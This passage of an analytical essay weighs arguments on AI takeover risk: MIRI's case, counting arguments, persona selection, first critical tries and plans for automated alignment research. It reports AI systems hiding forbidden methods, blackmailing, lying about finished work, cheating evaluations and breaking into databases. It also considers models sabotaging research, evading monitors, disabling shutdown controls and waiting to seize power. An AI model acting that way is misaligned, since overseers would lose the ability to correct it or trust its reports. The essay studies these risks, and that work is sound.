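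Vendrov writes in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that either Dalrymple is right and the technical problem of alignment is basically solved, or models have convinced an expert on AI risk that they are aligned when they are not. After a thousand hours, a persuasive misaligned model would leave a person just as convinced as an aligned one would, so the conviction has a likelihood ratio near 1, as does a pass on a test that the model recognises as a test. A commenter's more ordinary explanation is that people grow fond of whatever they spend a lot of time with. Dalrymple is aware of the problem, and told Alfour that some people should refuse to talk to language models at all, in case the models influence everyone else's judgement.

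None of this shows that he is wrong, and he may have noticed something real that the benchmarks miss. But other people can't adopt his factor of twelve unless they share his experience or trust his judgement of it.

The update also depends on superintelligence resembling today's language models. People disagree about this in the discussion of *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, and one person suggests that language models might not scale to superintelligence directly but could help build whatever comes next. Suppose someone accepts Dalrymple's 6.5% for superintelligence that works like a language model, but sees a 40% chance of some other design, for which the evidence leaves the risk at 45%. Their total risk is 0.6 × 6.5% + 0.4 × 45%, or about 22%.

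### Updating in the other direction

Others became more worried over the same period. The blogger Liam Robins put his P(doom) at 3.38% in 2025 and raised it a year later in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), a sixfold increase in the odds. One reason concerns the idea that reassured Dalrymple, that greater intelligence brings moral goodness. Robins points out that AI systems have become more intelligent but have still broken into other people's databases and sent each other secret messages, even while admitting that this was wrong.

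He calls this evidence fairly weak, so it can't account for much of the sixfold increase. If it was one and a half times as likely on the pessimistic view as otherwise, it would have raised his estimate from 3.38% to about 5%. He also says that he has become more doubtful that objective moral truths exist. If they don't, there is less reason to expect intelligent systems to discover them and behave accordingly. But this is a change in his philosophy, and audits and incident reports could not have settled whether it was right.

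## Whether training gives an AI the values its makers intend

How much a model's good behavior should reassure people depends on what values they think training gives it. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, thinks present methods would almost certainly give a superintelligence the wrong goals. Optimists think a model that has learned from human writing starts close to human values and then needs only modest steering.

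### MIRI's argument

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the whole case in four steps and then calls for a worldwide halt:

1. AI won't stop at human level. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power is easier than evolving a bigger brain.
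2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. To finish a project that takes years in a world full of surprises, it has to keep steering back towards its aim whenever something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish already does this on the board, without any feelings about winning.
3. The goals will be wrong. Developers don't write a goal into an AI. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, and they can't check what it ends up aiming at.
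4. Wrong goals would be lethal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and nobody able to interfere, so the AI would have a reason to take what people need to live. It would also be able to. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and so get through almost two centuries of thinking a week.

Some optimists hope that even an indifferent superintelligence would find people worth trading with. MIRI replies that people stopped keeping horses in exchange for their labor once they had cars, and slaughtered the surplus horses for glue.

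MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene forcefully and soon. The probabilities of the argument's four steps must average about 97% to multiply to 90%. Anyone asking how superintelligence would turn out already assumes the first step. But a reader who is certain of the other steps and sees only a 50% chance that the AI's goals will be wrong gets a 50% chance of extinction.

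### Why training might miss its target

Researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same score, so the AI couldn't learn from the score which goal its makers intended. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end of the level.

MIRI expects the same trouble on a larger scale. It distinguishes outer alignment, choosing a goal that would be safe for an AI to pursue, from inner alignment, getting the chosen goal into the AI. Stories about genies who grant wishes too literally are about outer alignment. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem, because developers can't yet make an AI want any particular thing, even a badly chosen one.

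Its main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but instead of wanting to spread their genes, people came to want things like sweet and fatty food. A taste for these was a good guide to nutrition until factories began making junk food. MIRI also compares training an AI to training a tiger not to bite. The tiger learns what happens when it bites, but it doesn't come to want its trainer to stay alive.

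If training doesn't determine an AI's goal, the odds seem to depend on which goals are possible. MIRI compares the possible goals to lottery tickets that nearly all lose, because most things an AI might want to do with the world leave no room for people.

### Small errors and strong optimisation

An AI whose goals are nearly right could still do great damage if it pursues them hard enough. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study mathematically whether an AI with disastrous values could pass a test of similarity to human values. In their model, developers train an AI until its values pass the test, then let it optimise the world.

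In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, which gives four possible outcomes. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a collision, at 0. The AI values the collision at 1, so it will choose the collision even though it agrees with people about the other three outcomes.

The problem is worse when the range of outcomes is continuous. If the test allows any disagreement between the AI's values and human ones, however little, an AI can pass with values that match ours except in a small enough region around the worst possible outcome, which it ranks best. With enough power, the AI will find that outcome.

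In the third model, the AI cares about everything people care about but gives those things the wrong weights. Suppose people value the world at 2a + b, where a and b measure two good things, and the AI has learned a + 2b. For example, let a and b be scores for the woodland and meadow wildlife on an estate. If the two scores can add up to at most 10, the owner wants only woodland, which is worth 20 to her. The AI makes it all meadow, which is worth 10 to her, so she loses half the value because of a modest mistake about the weights.

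The loss depends on which combinations are possible. If the limit is a² + b² = 100, a mixed estate does better than before, and the owner's best possible result is worth 22.4 to her. The AI chooses a = 4.5 and b = 8.9, which is worth 17.9 to her, or 80% of that maximum.

But other mistakes about the weights can do much more harm. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant AI that cares about the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. The AI could always prefer more of each and still have values that lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

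They admit that they have proved only that catastrophic values can pass the tests, not that training is likely to produce them. The thin spike is unnatural for an AI to learn, and they expect that the most natural values to pass a strict test would be well aligned. To estimate the probability of catastrophic values, someone would have to say how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. Assuming that simpler values are more likely isn't enough, because the estimate can be large or small depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

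### What counting leaves out

Carlsmith has discussed a counting argument for scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. An AI that sincerely wants what its makers want needs fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any goal, since behaving well for now would serve them all. On this argument, there are "more" schemers than sincere AIs, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

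Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. There are 100 million ways to pair two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. Researchers trained a network on 992 of these addition problems. There are 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 ways to answer all 992 correctly and give any of the possible sums for the rest, and in almost all of them, nearly all the other answers are wrong. By the counting argument, the network should have learned nothing useful, but such networks do learn to add pairs they weren't trained on.

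Some networks fit their training data but fail on new examples, and they can be close to networks that succeed. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and little better than chance on the new examples. Ordinary training produced a network close to these, but it scored 98.5% on the new examples. Ordinary training is evidently not a random draw from all the networks that fit the training data.

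Counting possible AIs also requires deciding what counts as one possibility. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is one third if the line's two ends are chosen at random, one half if its midpoint is chosen at random along a radius, and one quarter if its midpoint is chosen at random from anywhere inside the circle. Similarly, the share of possible AIs that are friendly depends on whether we count goals, network weights or patterns of behaviour.

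A commenter on that post objects that friendly goals make up a tiny share under almost any way of counting. The post's author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet clever animals with legs are common because evolution selected for legs. The commenter accepts that the answer depends mostly on how training changes the odds. His own illustrative numbers show how someone can believe the counting argument and still arrive at even odds. They start with a friendly superintelligence being absurdly improbable, then rise to about 20% for one built on human text and perhaps 50% after further training.

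Belrose and Pope have shown that counting can't support a figure like 90%. Their title makes a stronger claim, which the addition experiment doesn't support. Researchers could tell that the network had learned to add by checking its answers to new problems of the same kind. But an AI that could really seize power would be in a situation unlike any in its training. Belrose and Pope say training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet, but junk food is an example of what happens when those situations change.

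### Starting from human writing

Evolution couldn't have made people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of a gene until recently. Language models, as Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human text in pre-training, before developers start rewarding them for being honest and helpful. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the analogy with evolution in place of evidence.

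Most researchers did not expect this. Transformer reports that in 2019 Bengio, Russell and LeCun were still debating whether an AI could ever understand human values. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, now says that models understand human values "fairly innately" after pre-training.

Harry Law gives the fullest version of the optimistic case in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026). People's writing is full of judgements about what is fair, rude, cruel or reasonable, and a model can't predict that writing well without learning how those judgements work. Later training, known as post-training, selects from what the model already knows. Law expects partial alignment to be the normal result. An earlier post, also called *Alignment By Default* and written before today's chatbots, gave the idea about a 10% chance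 of working.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pre-training as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the assistant. Anthropic says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained language models from scratch and varied how much of the training text was about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs. This mix influenced how aligned the models were. Post-training weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

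A model's understanding of human values is reassuring about superintelligence only if the model acts on those values, keeps doing so through much more training, and ends up close enough to what people want. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 51%. To agree with MIRI that the goals have at least a 90% chance of being wrong, a person who gave all three the same chance would have to put it at 46% or less.

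### Understanding values and acting on them

Law himself raises the objection that a model, like a good actor, can play a saint or a murderer. He agrees that a model straight out of pre-training will write cruel text as readily as kind text if the prompt calls for it. But he argues that post-training only has to select a character the model can already play, which is much easier than inventing one.

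That answer is sound but incomplete. Developers choose by rewarding behaviour, and an assistant that is only pretending to be sincere behaves just like a sincere one as long as pretending is rewarded. Rewards can't separate the two, so the result depends on which character the model was more likely to adopt to begin with. Human writing should favour the sincere one, because far more of the helpful people in it are sincere than are plotting to seize power. But a model also learns that it is an AI, and a lot of fiction is about AIs that plot. The experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that such stories influence models and that developers could counteract that influence.

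Human motives are not all good, either, and Law writes that models inherit "all of us". Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, sometimes reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again in a permitted way to avoid detection. In an earlier Claude model, Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to desperation, and strengthening it made the model more likely to resort to blackmail. Law thinks such faults resemble those of an overworked professional, so better instructions and supervision can fix them. That is a reasonable hope for an assistant but less comforting for a superintelligence, because supervision is what keeps many ambitious people from abusing power.

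### What longer training does to character

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate human writing, but developers increasingly add reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results. The pessimists' best reply to Law is that enough reinforcement learning could replace the character the model got from that writing.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that superintelligent AI is likely to be ruthless. He agrees that today's language models aren't, because they got their abilities almost entirely by imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. He argues that going further requires choosing actions for their consequences, and that a system good at this tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

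In a reply to a reader, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position would invent new sciences. To do the same, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he thinks the choice would have to depend on the ideas' results. Over the centuries, this process would dilute what the models had learned from human writing until it no longer mattered. The reader objects that humans have done this without becoming ruthless, because they have social instincts. A model that imitates people well enough might keep something like those instincts and use them to decide what to learn.

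Nine months after Byrnes wrote, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their proof makes it harder to maintain that language models can't get far beyond existing knowledge. Byrnes could reply that the extra ability came from reinforcement learning. In that case, the training he fears is already under way, and the character of the newest models is a fair test of his prediction.

Small experiments give mixed results. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes language models that researchers trained to have certain preferences, including one for cheese and one for American options, and then trained further by reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the further training used harmless prompts and gave no reward for dropping either preference. The cheese preference stayed between 90.0% and 99.7% across set-ups, but the American one ended anywhere from 18.8% to 89.0%. After ordinary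 training on coding tasks, the American preference was 59.5% in a model whose rules the researchers had simply assigned and 77.0% in one whose rules were based on values.

So a trait can fade even when nobody is trying to remove it, and some traits last much longer than others. Before relying on a model's honesty, a developer would want to know whether that honesty is more like the taste for cheese or the taste for American products. But reinforcement learning can also teach beneficial traits. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes using it this way, and the traits carried over to other subjects and to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

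### How close is close enough

Carlsmith thinks MIRI's conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that an AI's values must be exactly right. He accepts that if a superintelligence optimises the whole future for slightly wrong values, the result could be nearly worthless to people, and he finds it plausible that current methods produce strange motives. But he thinks developers shouldn't be building an AI that optimises the whole future. Even one with perfect long-term goals would have a reason to take over, and an irreversible takeover counts as a catastrophe under the definition of a good outcome used here, however kind the AI is.

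Carlsmith would aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. He compares this refusal to honesty. An honest person doesn't tell a lie today to prevent herself from telling five tomorrow, because she is judging the act itself, not trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Two people can draw the line around lying in slightly different places and both be safe to deal with. Similarly, image classifiers sort ordinary photographs well enough to be useful, even though specially altered pictures fool them in ways that would never fool a person.

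This makes the thin spike much less of a concern, since it is dangerous only when an AI searches everywhere for the highest value. Cross and colleagues themselves suggest limiting the search. If an AI picks at random from the best 1% of its options, and the spike covers one option in a million, the AI will pick the spike one time in 10,000. But it will also usually miss the best option, which companies want AIs to find.

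The same pressure works against refusals. If an AI is supposed to make money without breaking the law, the law limits how it can do so, and a clever enough AI may find a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover. Suppose its scruples have a 99% chance of ruling out any given route to power. If it can think of ten routes and the chances are independent, there is a 90% chance that they rule out all ten. If it can think of 500, the chance is below 1%. A general aversion to taking power would do far better because it would cover all the routes at once, but only if training can instil one that is general enough.

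Carlsmith's argument is strongest for AIs somewhat more capable than today's, which would know of fewer routes to power than a superintelligence would and might fail if they tried one. He wants to use such AIs to make their successors safe. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that trusting strange, smarter-than-human minds to turn down power could work, but he says it "seems extremely dangerous".

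### Evidence that would favour each side

Carlsmith complains that pessimists count only the evidence that alignment is hard. For example, they cite Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023, but not the scarcity of similar cases since. He also notes that when models have misbehaved, it has mostly been for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or staying in operation. As of late 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a bizarre long-term goal.

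MIRI can say that many of the problems won't appear until AIs are much more capable. That is consistent, but it limits how much the absence of bizarre goals so far can count as evidence either way. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals. She thinks the chance of seeing no bizarre goals by now was 70% if she is right and 95% if she is wrong. Her confidence should fall only to about 87%.

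Law names two findings that would count against him. One is that models straight out of pre-training tend towards human behaviour equally under all prompts. The other is that post-training can align an AI that has never learned from anything human as easily as it aligns a language model. Both would test whether pre-training helps. Even if neither finding held, MIRI could still be right about superintelligence, because the benefit of pre-training might not last.

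The LessWrong version of *The Persona Selection Model* lists as an open question whether models keep behaving like human characters as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, and how anyone would notice if they stopped. Optimists should expect a model's character to hold up as this training grows, and its faults to remain recognisably human. Pessimists should expect honesty to weaken wherever it reduces reward, and models to pursue aims that make sense only as by-products of how developers scored them. The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for the pessimists' view, since the agents focused mainly on how the evaluation scored them.

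Developers could measure the trend directly by giving a model a character and then repeatedly doubling the amount of later training. If each doubling removed a tenth of what remained of a trait, only 35% would be left after ten doublings. If the trait instead levelled off at 80% of its original strength, Law's view would look much stronger, at least for models that can't yet tell which answers the experimenters want.

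## Whether mistakes can be corrected before they are fatal

An AI with the wrong values is much less dangerous if its makers notice the mistake and can still retrain it. Most engineering becomes safe because engineers study failures and fix their causes. When a boiler bursts, they work out why and give the next one a better valve. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working at the first AI able to defeat humanity. Their critics expect a long run of smaller failures that people survive and learn from. People who agree on how often alignment methods fail can still give very different odds of a good outcome if they disagree about whether failures can be corrected in time.

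### The first AI that could win

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, divides AI development at the point where an AI, or a group of AIs, could kill everyone if it chose to. Researchers can catch and fix an AI's misbehavior before that point, but a failure after it leaves nobody to fix it. Methods developed on weaker systems, which never had the option of killing everyone, therefore have to work the first time on a stronger system that does.

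Suppose a country is thinking of making Bob its dictator, and first lets him play dictator of a small town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out, so the trial is a poor guide to what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to trick a weak AI into believing that it has a chance to take over. This would test only AIs that fall for the trick, and an AI that is told it has a weapon is in a different situation from one that has built one. Researchers could also study an AI's internals to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. But that requires a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and the first real test of that theory would come when an error is fatal.

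In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) compares the problem to building space probes. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that leaked past a valve, built up during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. Ground tests could not reproduce those conditions. And NASA understood the physics of its probe far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model.

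The Viking 1 lander on Mars could receive new software by radio, so engineers could repair some faults from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another update. AI developers similarly rely on being able to retrain a model or switch it off. If a misaligned AI disabled those controls, developers could no longer correct any other mistake.

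None of this requires AI's abilities to jump suddenly. In 1940 the German army entered France one battalion after another, but by the time the French learned that tanks could get through the Ardennes forest quickly, they had no time to extend their fortifications. Yudkowsky also doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his earlier list of reasons for pessimism, covers only problems people are not on course to solve in time, on what he calls the first critical try.

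### How much carries over

Critics have long accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. In a passage that a reader quotes under *Irretrievability*, Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. Yudkowsky answers that he never said people would learn nothing. NASA learned from every earlier probe and still lost the Mars Observer, so the question is whether people will learn enough.

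His examples can't settle that, because they show only that a well-prepared first attempt may fail. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update, so a project that nobody can reach to repair may also go well for a long time. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, but that change of conditions affects few machines. An AI's discovery that it could win seems much more likely to affect its behaviour, since it changes what the AI stands to gain by misbehaving. It is therefore unwise to assume that good behaviour will carry over, though it might.

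In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the alignment researcher Sam Marks prefers to think in terms of several critical tries. He suggests that each new level of capability brings some probability of irreversible catastrophe, and that preparing with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that probability. The tries end either in catastrophe or with AIs that can safely handle the rest. If there were six tries with a 5% risk in each, the total risk would be about 26%. Preparation that halved the risk in each try would lower the total to about 14%. Marks and Yudkowsky agree that some failures would be irreversible, but they disagree about how much preparation helps, and neither has measured it.

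In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) asks whether there has to be a critical try. He ties the idea to the first point, if any, at which AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly that they could take control if they tried. If people never let AIs get into that position, there is no critical try. But avoiding it indefinitely would take either very strong safeguards or a decision not to build superintelligence.

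### Many small failures

Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who left his AI safety job, expects people to get many attempts. "We can fail at it many times and still be OK", he writes in a passage that Transformer quotes. He thinks no new model will gain a decisive lead, because building one takes enormous amounts of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. A new model would therefore be only a little ahead of the older ones that helped check it. When xAI's Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the episode was ugly, but it showed developers something to avoid.

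His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* adds some evidence that repairs work. In one experiment, researchers built a lie detector from a model's internal activity, then trained a model against its readings, and the share of lies fell from 25% to 5%. He also observes that models aren't clever enough to hide a plan to take over the world, yet they have never written one out in their reasoning. He would use each aligned model to help supervise the next. He says he is fairly, but not fully, convinced of all this.

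Models can now solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so the absence of takeover plans is weaker evidence than it was when he wrote. The July attack on Hugging Face still partly fits his view, because it was a serious failure that people survived, noticed and investigated.

In the debate under *A non-review*, an alignment researcher extends the story of Bob. In practice, he argues, there would be many Bobs, who would start as interns, go on to manage teams of other Bobs, and might eventually run a town and then a province. A betrayal would come as a surprise only if every Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in the rest of his work, which the researcher finds very unlikely. If things go badly, he expects it will be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

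Another commenter replies that fixing the scheming that people can see doesn't show that their monitors would catch an AI with a real opportunity to take over. An AI might not think about taking over until it could win. The monitors' first true test would come then, and if they failed, nobody could improve them and try again.

Whether people get a warning therefore depends on how willing a misaligned AI would be to wait. One that expects to be replaced by a successor with different goals might gamble on a 10% chance of success, because waiting would leave it with nothing. Its attempt would probably fail and alert everyone. But if successive models share the same goals, an early one can wait for a later one to succeed. Models that one company trains by similar methods may well share goals, so a long series of them could be less likely to produce a warning than it seems.

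Hubinger thinks people may get only one attempt, even if no model has a decisive lead. In a reply to Garriga-Alonso, he agreed that a single new model probably couldn't take over the world directly. He worries more that a misaligned model will help design its successor, give it the same hidden goals, and leave the takeover to a later generation. The fatal mistake would then happen while the AI responsible still seemed too weak to be a threat.

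### The automated alignment researcher

AI companies nevertheless plan to use their models in this way, because they think it is the best chance of keeping up. Leike's version of the plan spares people from having to align a superintelligence themselves:

1. Developers build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good as human experts at alignment research, and align it well enough to trust it with the work.
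2. People check its results, which they can do because alignment research is their own field.
3. Many copies of it work out how to align a more capable successor.
4. The successor does the same for the next generation, and so on up to superintelligence.

Leike described an earlier form of the plan in a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He was then setting up a team at OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, and the team aimed to solve the problem within four years. Leike was optimistic partly because he thought checking work is usually easier than producing it. For example, if an assistant points to a bug in a long program, a person can confirm the bug far more quickly than she could have found it.

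The OpenAI programme later collapsed, but Leike kept the plan when he moved to Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* he argues that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an AI as good as they are can too. By January 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

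Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of the plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each fault for up to two days, reading the literature, proposing and trying out training methods, and sharing the results. The agents never saw the test questions, and the experimenters kept one further test secret from them.

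For each of the ten faults, the agents' leading method improved the score on the secret test. Methods that the experimenters selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The experimenters then gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose their own ideas for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

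The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But the plan depends less on AI beating human experts than on AI doing a lot of useful work cheaply, which these agents did. In another trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 do alignment training on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored close to the version Anthropic released on the ten faults.

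The monitors also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid that they had broken a rule. Chen and colleagues could exclude these runs because they knew what cheating would look like. They had deliberately chosen faults that existing tests can score, and left out harder problems such as how to supervise an AI more capable than its supervisor.

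### Research that nobody can score

*Alignment is not solved* concedes that the plan is weakest on those harder problems. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success, and made little progress. Deciding whether an experiment on a small model has any bearing on a superintelligence is one such task. He suggests that automated researchers could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, keeping the interesting results and replicating them repeatedly.

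Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, doubt that this would be enough, even if no AI were trying to sabotage the research. At the end of each generation, researchers have to estimate the probability that the next one is safe. Nobody can measure that directly, so they have to judge how much their indirect evidence is worth and then combine it. Even if they did every experiment correctly, they could produce a badly overconfident estimate by treating overlapping pieces of evidence as independent.

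Human researchers make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find, partly because developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people miss. An AI will also make some errors that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is taking a test. Today's models already misreport their work. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, the model lied about having finished them 29% of the time.

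Scientists normally correct their mistakes eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists were confident that light travelled through an invisible ether, until later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. The mistake lasted for decades without causing a disaster. If researchers wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, they may find out only after they have switched it on, when it could be too late to correct the mistake.

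Replication also catches fewer errors when copies of one model do all of it. A reader of Leike's essay points out that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses a fatal flaw 20% of the time. Five independent reviewers would all miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if half of those misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, all five will miss the flaw about 10% of the time, and a thousand copies would do no better. Using models from several companies should help, though perhaps not much, since they learn from largely the same text.

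### Trusting the researcher

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls using an automated researcher to work on alignment "a very good plan", but explains why people should still work on the hard parts themselves. His most serious objection is that the automated researcher has to be aligned before anyone can rely on it, which may require already having solved some of the problems it is supposed to solve. Whether it does depends on whether models, as they improve, become useful researchers before they develop misalignment that people can't detect.

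If the misalignment comes first, the plan could do more harm than good. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, people would at best know that they couldn't trust their most useful tools, and so lose the benefit of them. At worst, they would trust the tools and not notice them sabotaging the research. The sabotage could be simple. Hubinger mentions a model that reverses the sign of an experiment's result, which takes hardly any reasoning and so leaves little for a monitor to find.

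Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan fails even without this problem. They argue in their book that a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and that one clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. A 2025 essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, responds to both claims. Ten thousand copies of an excellent researcher, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of research in a year, so no single copy would have to be a genius. Each generation would only have to build a slightly more capable successor, so none would have to align something vastly cleverer than itself.

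The essay also argues that the first generation needn't be fully trustworthy. Most people, even kind ones, might not be safe with absolute power. An AI that reliably follows instructions on year-long research projects could still help build one that follows them on two-year projects. Several of the one-year agents could check different parts of a two-year agent's work. They could also ask it questions about past events, with the answers hidden from it, and grade its replies. The essay calls this a "basin of instruction following", in which partial alignment leads to better alignment.

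Critics in the comments reply that this assumes most of what it needs to prove. Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour, and checking a program is much easier than checking whether a change to an AI has made it more obedient. In one early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball because this fooled the people grading it. An AI could similarly learn to write arguments for a new AI's safety that convince the people grading them but are wrong.

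Alignment improves if each generation of AI corrects more faults than it adds, but if each passes on a little less alignment than it received, the losses accumulate, as they do in the chains of AI overseers that Engels and colleagues studied. The essay concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments are compatible with a probability of takeover anywhere from 10 to 90%. That range seems about right for the arguments on both sides. Carlsmith is similarly undecided in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, writing that people have "a real shot" and many ways to fail.

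### Running out of time

Leike and Hubinger both fear that there may not be enough time to carry out even a sound plan. AI that can do alignment research can also help build more capable AI. If it speeds up both kinds of work equally, they still finish in the same order. Suppose that, at today's pace, aligning the next generation of AI would take ten years and building it would take eight, so alignment would be two years late. If AI made all the work ten times as fast, alignment would be only about ten weeks late, and a short pause would close the gap.

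But AI may not speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up building new models. People can't read and judge results ten times as fast, and their judgement is most needed in the parts of alignment research that nobody can score. If AI makes alignment research only four times as fast, it takes two and a half years, while the new model is ready in under ten months. Developers would then have to wait about twenty months with a more powerful product almost within reach. The technical plan would still work, but only if the companies chose to wait or governments made them.

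### Relying on luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made an earlier case for modest optimism that doesn't assume companies or governments will behave well. In *Success without dignity* he puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety hardly grows and nobody has a surprising new idea. He expects the world's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, as he thinks most successful human ventures do, but safeguards with large gaps may still prevent a takeover.

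He imagines that AIs of roughly human ability turn out to be easy to align. Aligned AIs then greatly outnumber misaligned ones, and people use them to look for better alignment methods, strengthen computer security and demonstrate the dangers to governments. Alignment research wouldn't have to keep pace with AI forever, because a decisive solution or a convincing demonstration could change what everyone does next.

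Karnofsky considers three ways this might fail and gives each less than a 50% chance. AI could move quickly past human level before people can make use of aligned systems, even human-level AIs might have dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned AIs could do catastrophic damage despite being outnumbered. The combined risk could still be high. If each failure had a 40% chance, the three were independent, and any one was enough to cause a takeover, the chance of avoiding all three would be only about 22%.

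Some of his grounds for hope have also weakened. When he wrote, the most capable models had received only "tiny amounts" of reinforcement learning. He considered this a good sign but guessed that the situation would get worse, and developers have since greatly increased the amount they use. But his main claim was modest, and Karnofsky has said elsewhere, in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, that he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of takeover under 10% or over 90%.

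Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same situation in March 2026. He argued that if people solve alignment on the present path, it will be because they got lucky, and he can't see how the probability of extinction could be below 25%. His example of how people solve a hard problem is the Apollo programme, whose engineers worked through remote possibilities in advance. He thinks the response to AI looks more like the response to COVID. He says that AI capabilities receive more than a hundred times as much investment as safety, and that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development under certain conditions. Cryptographers, by comparison, commonly spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. Dickens thinks the plan to have AI solve alignment, which Hubinger calls very good, is horrifyingly bad because it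 applies a method of unknown reliability to a problem of unknown difficulty.

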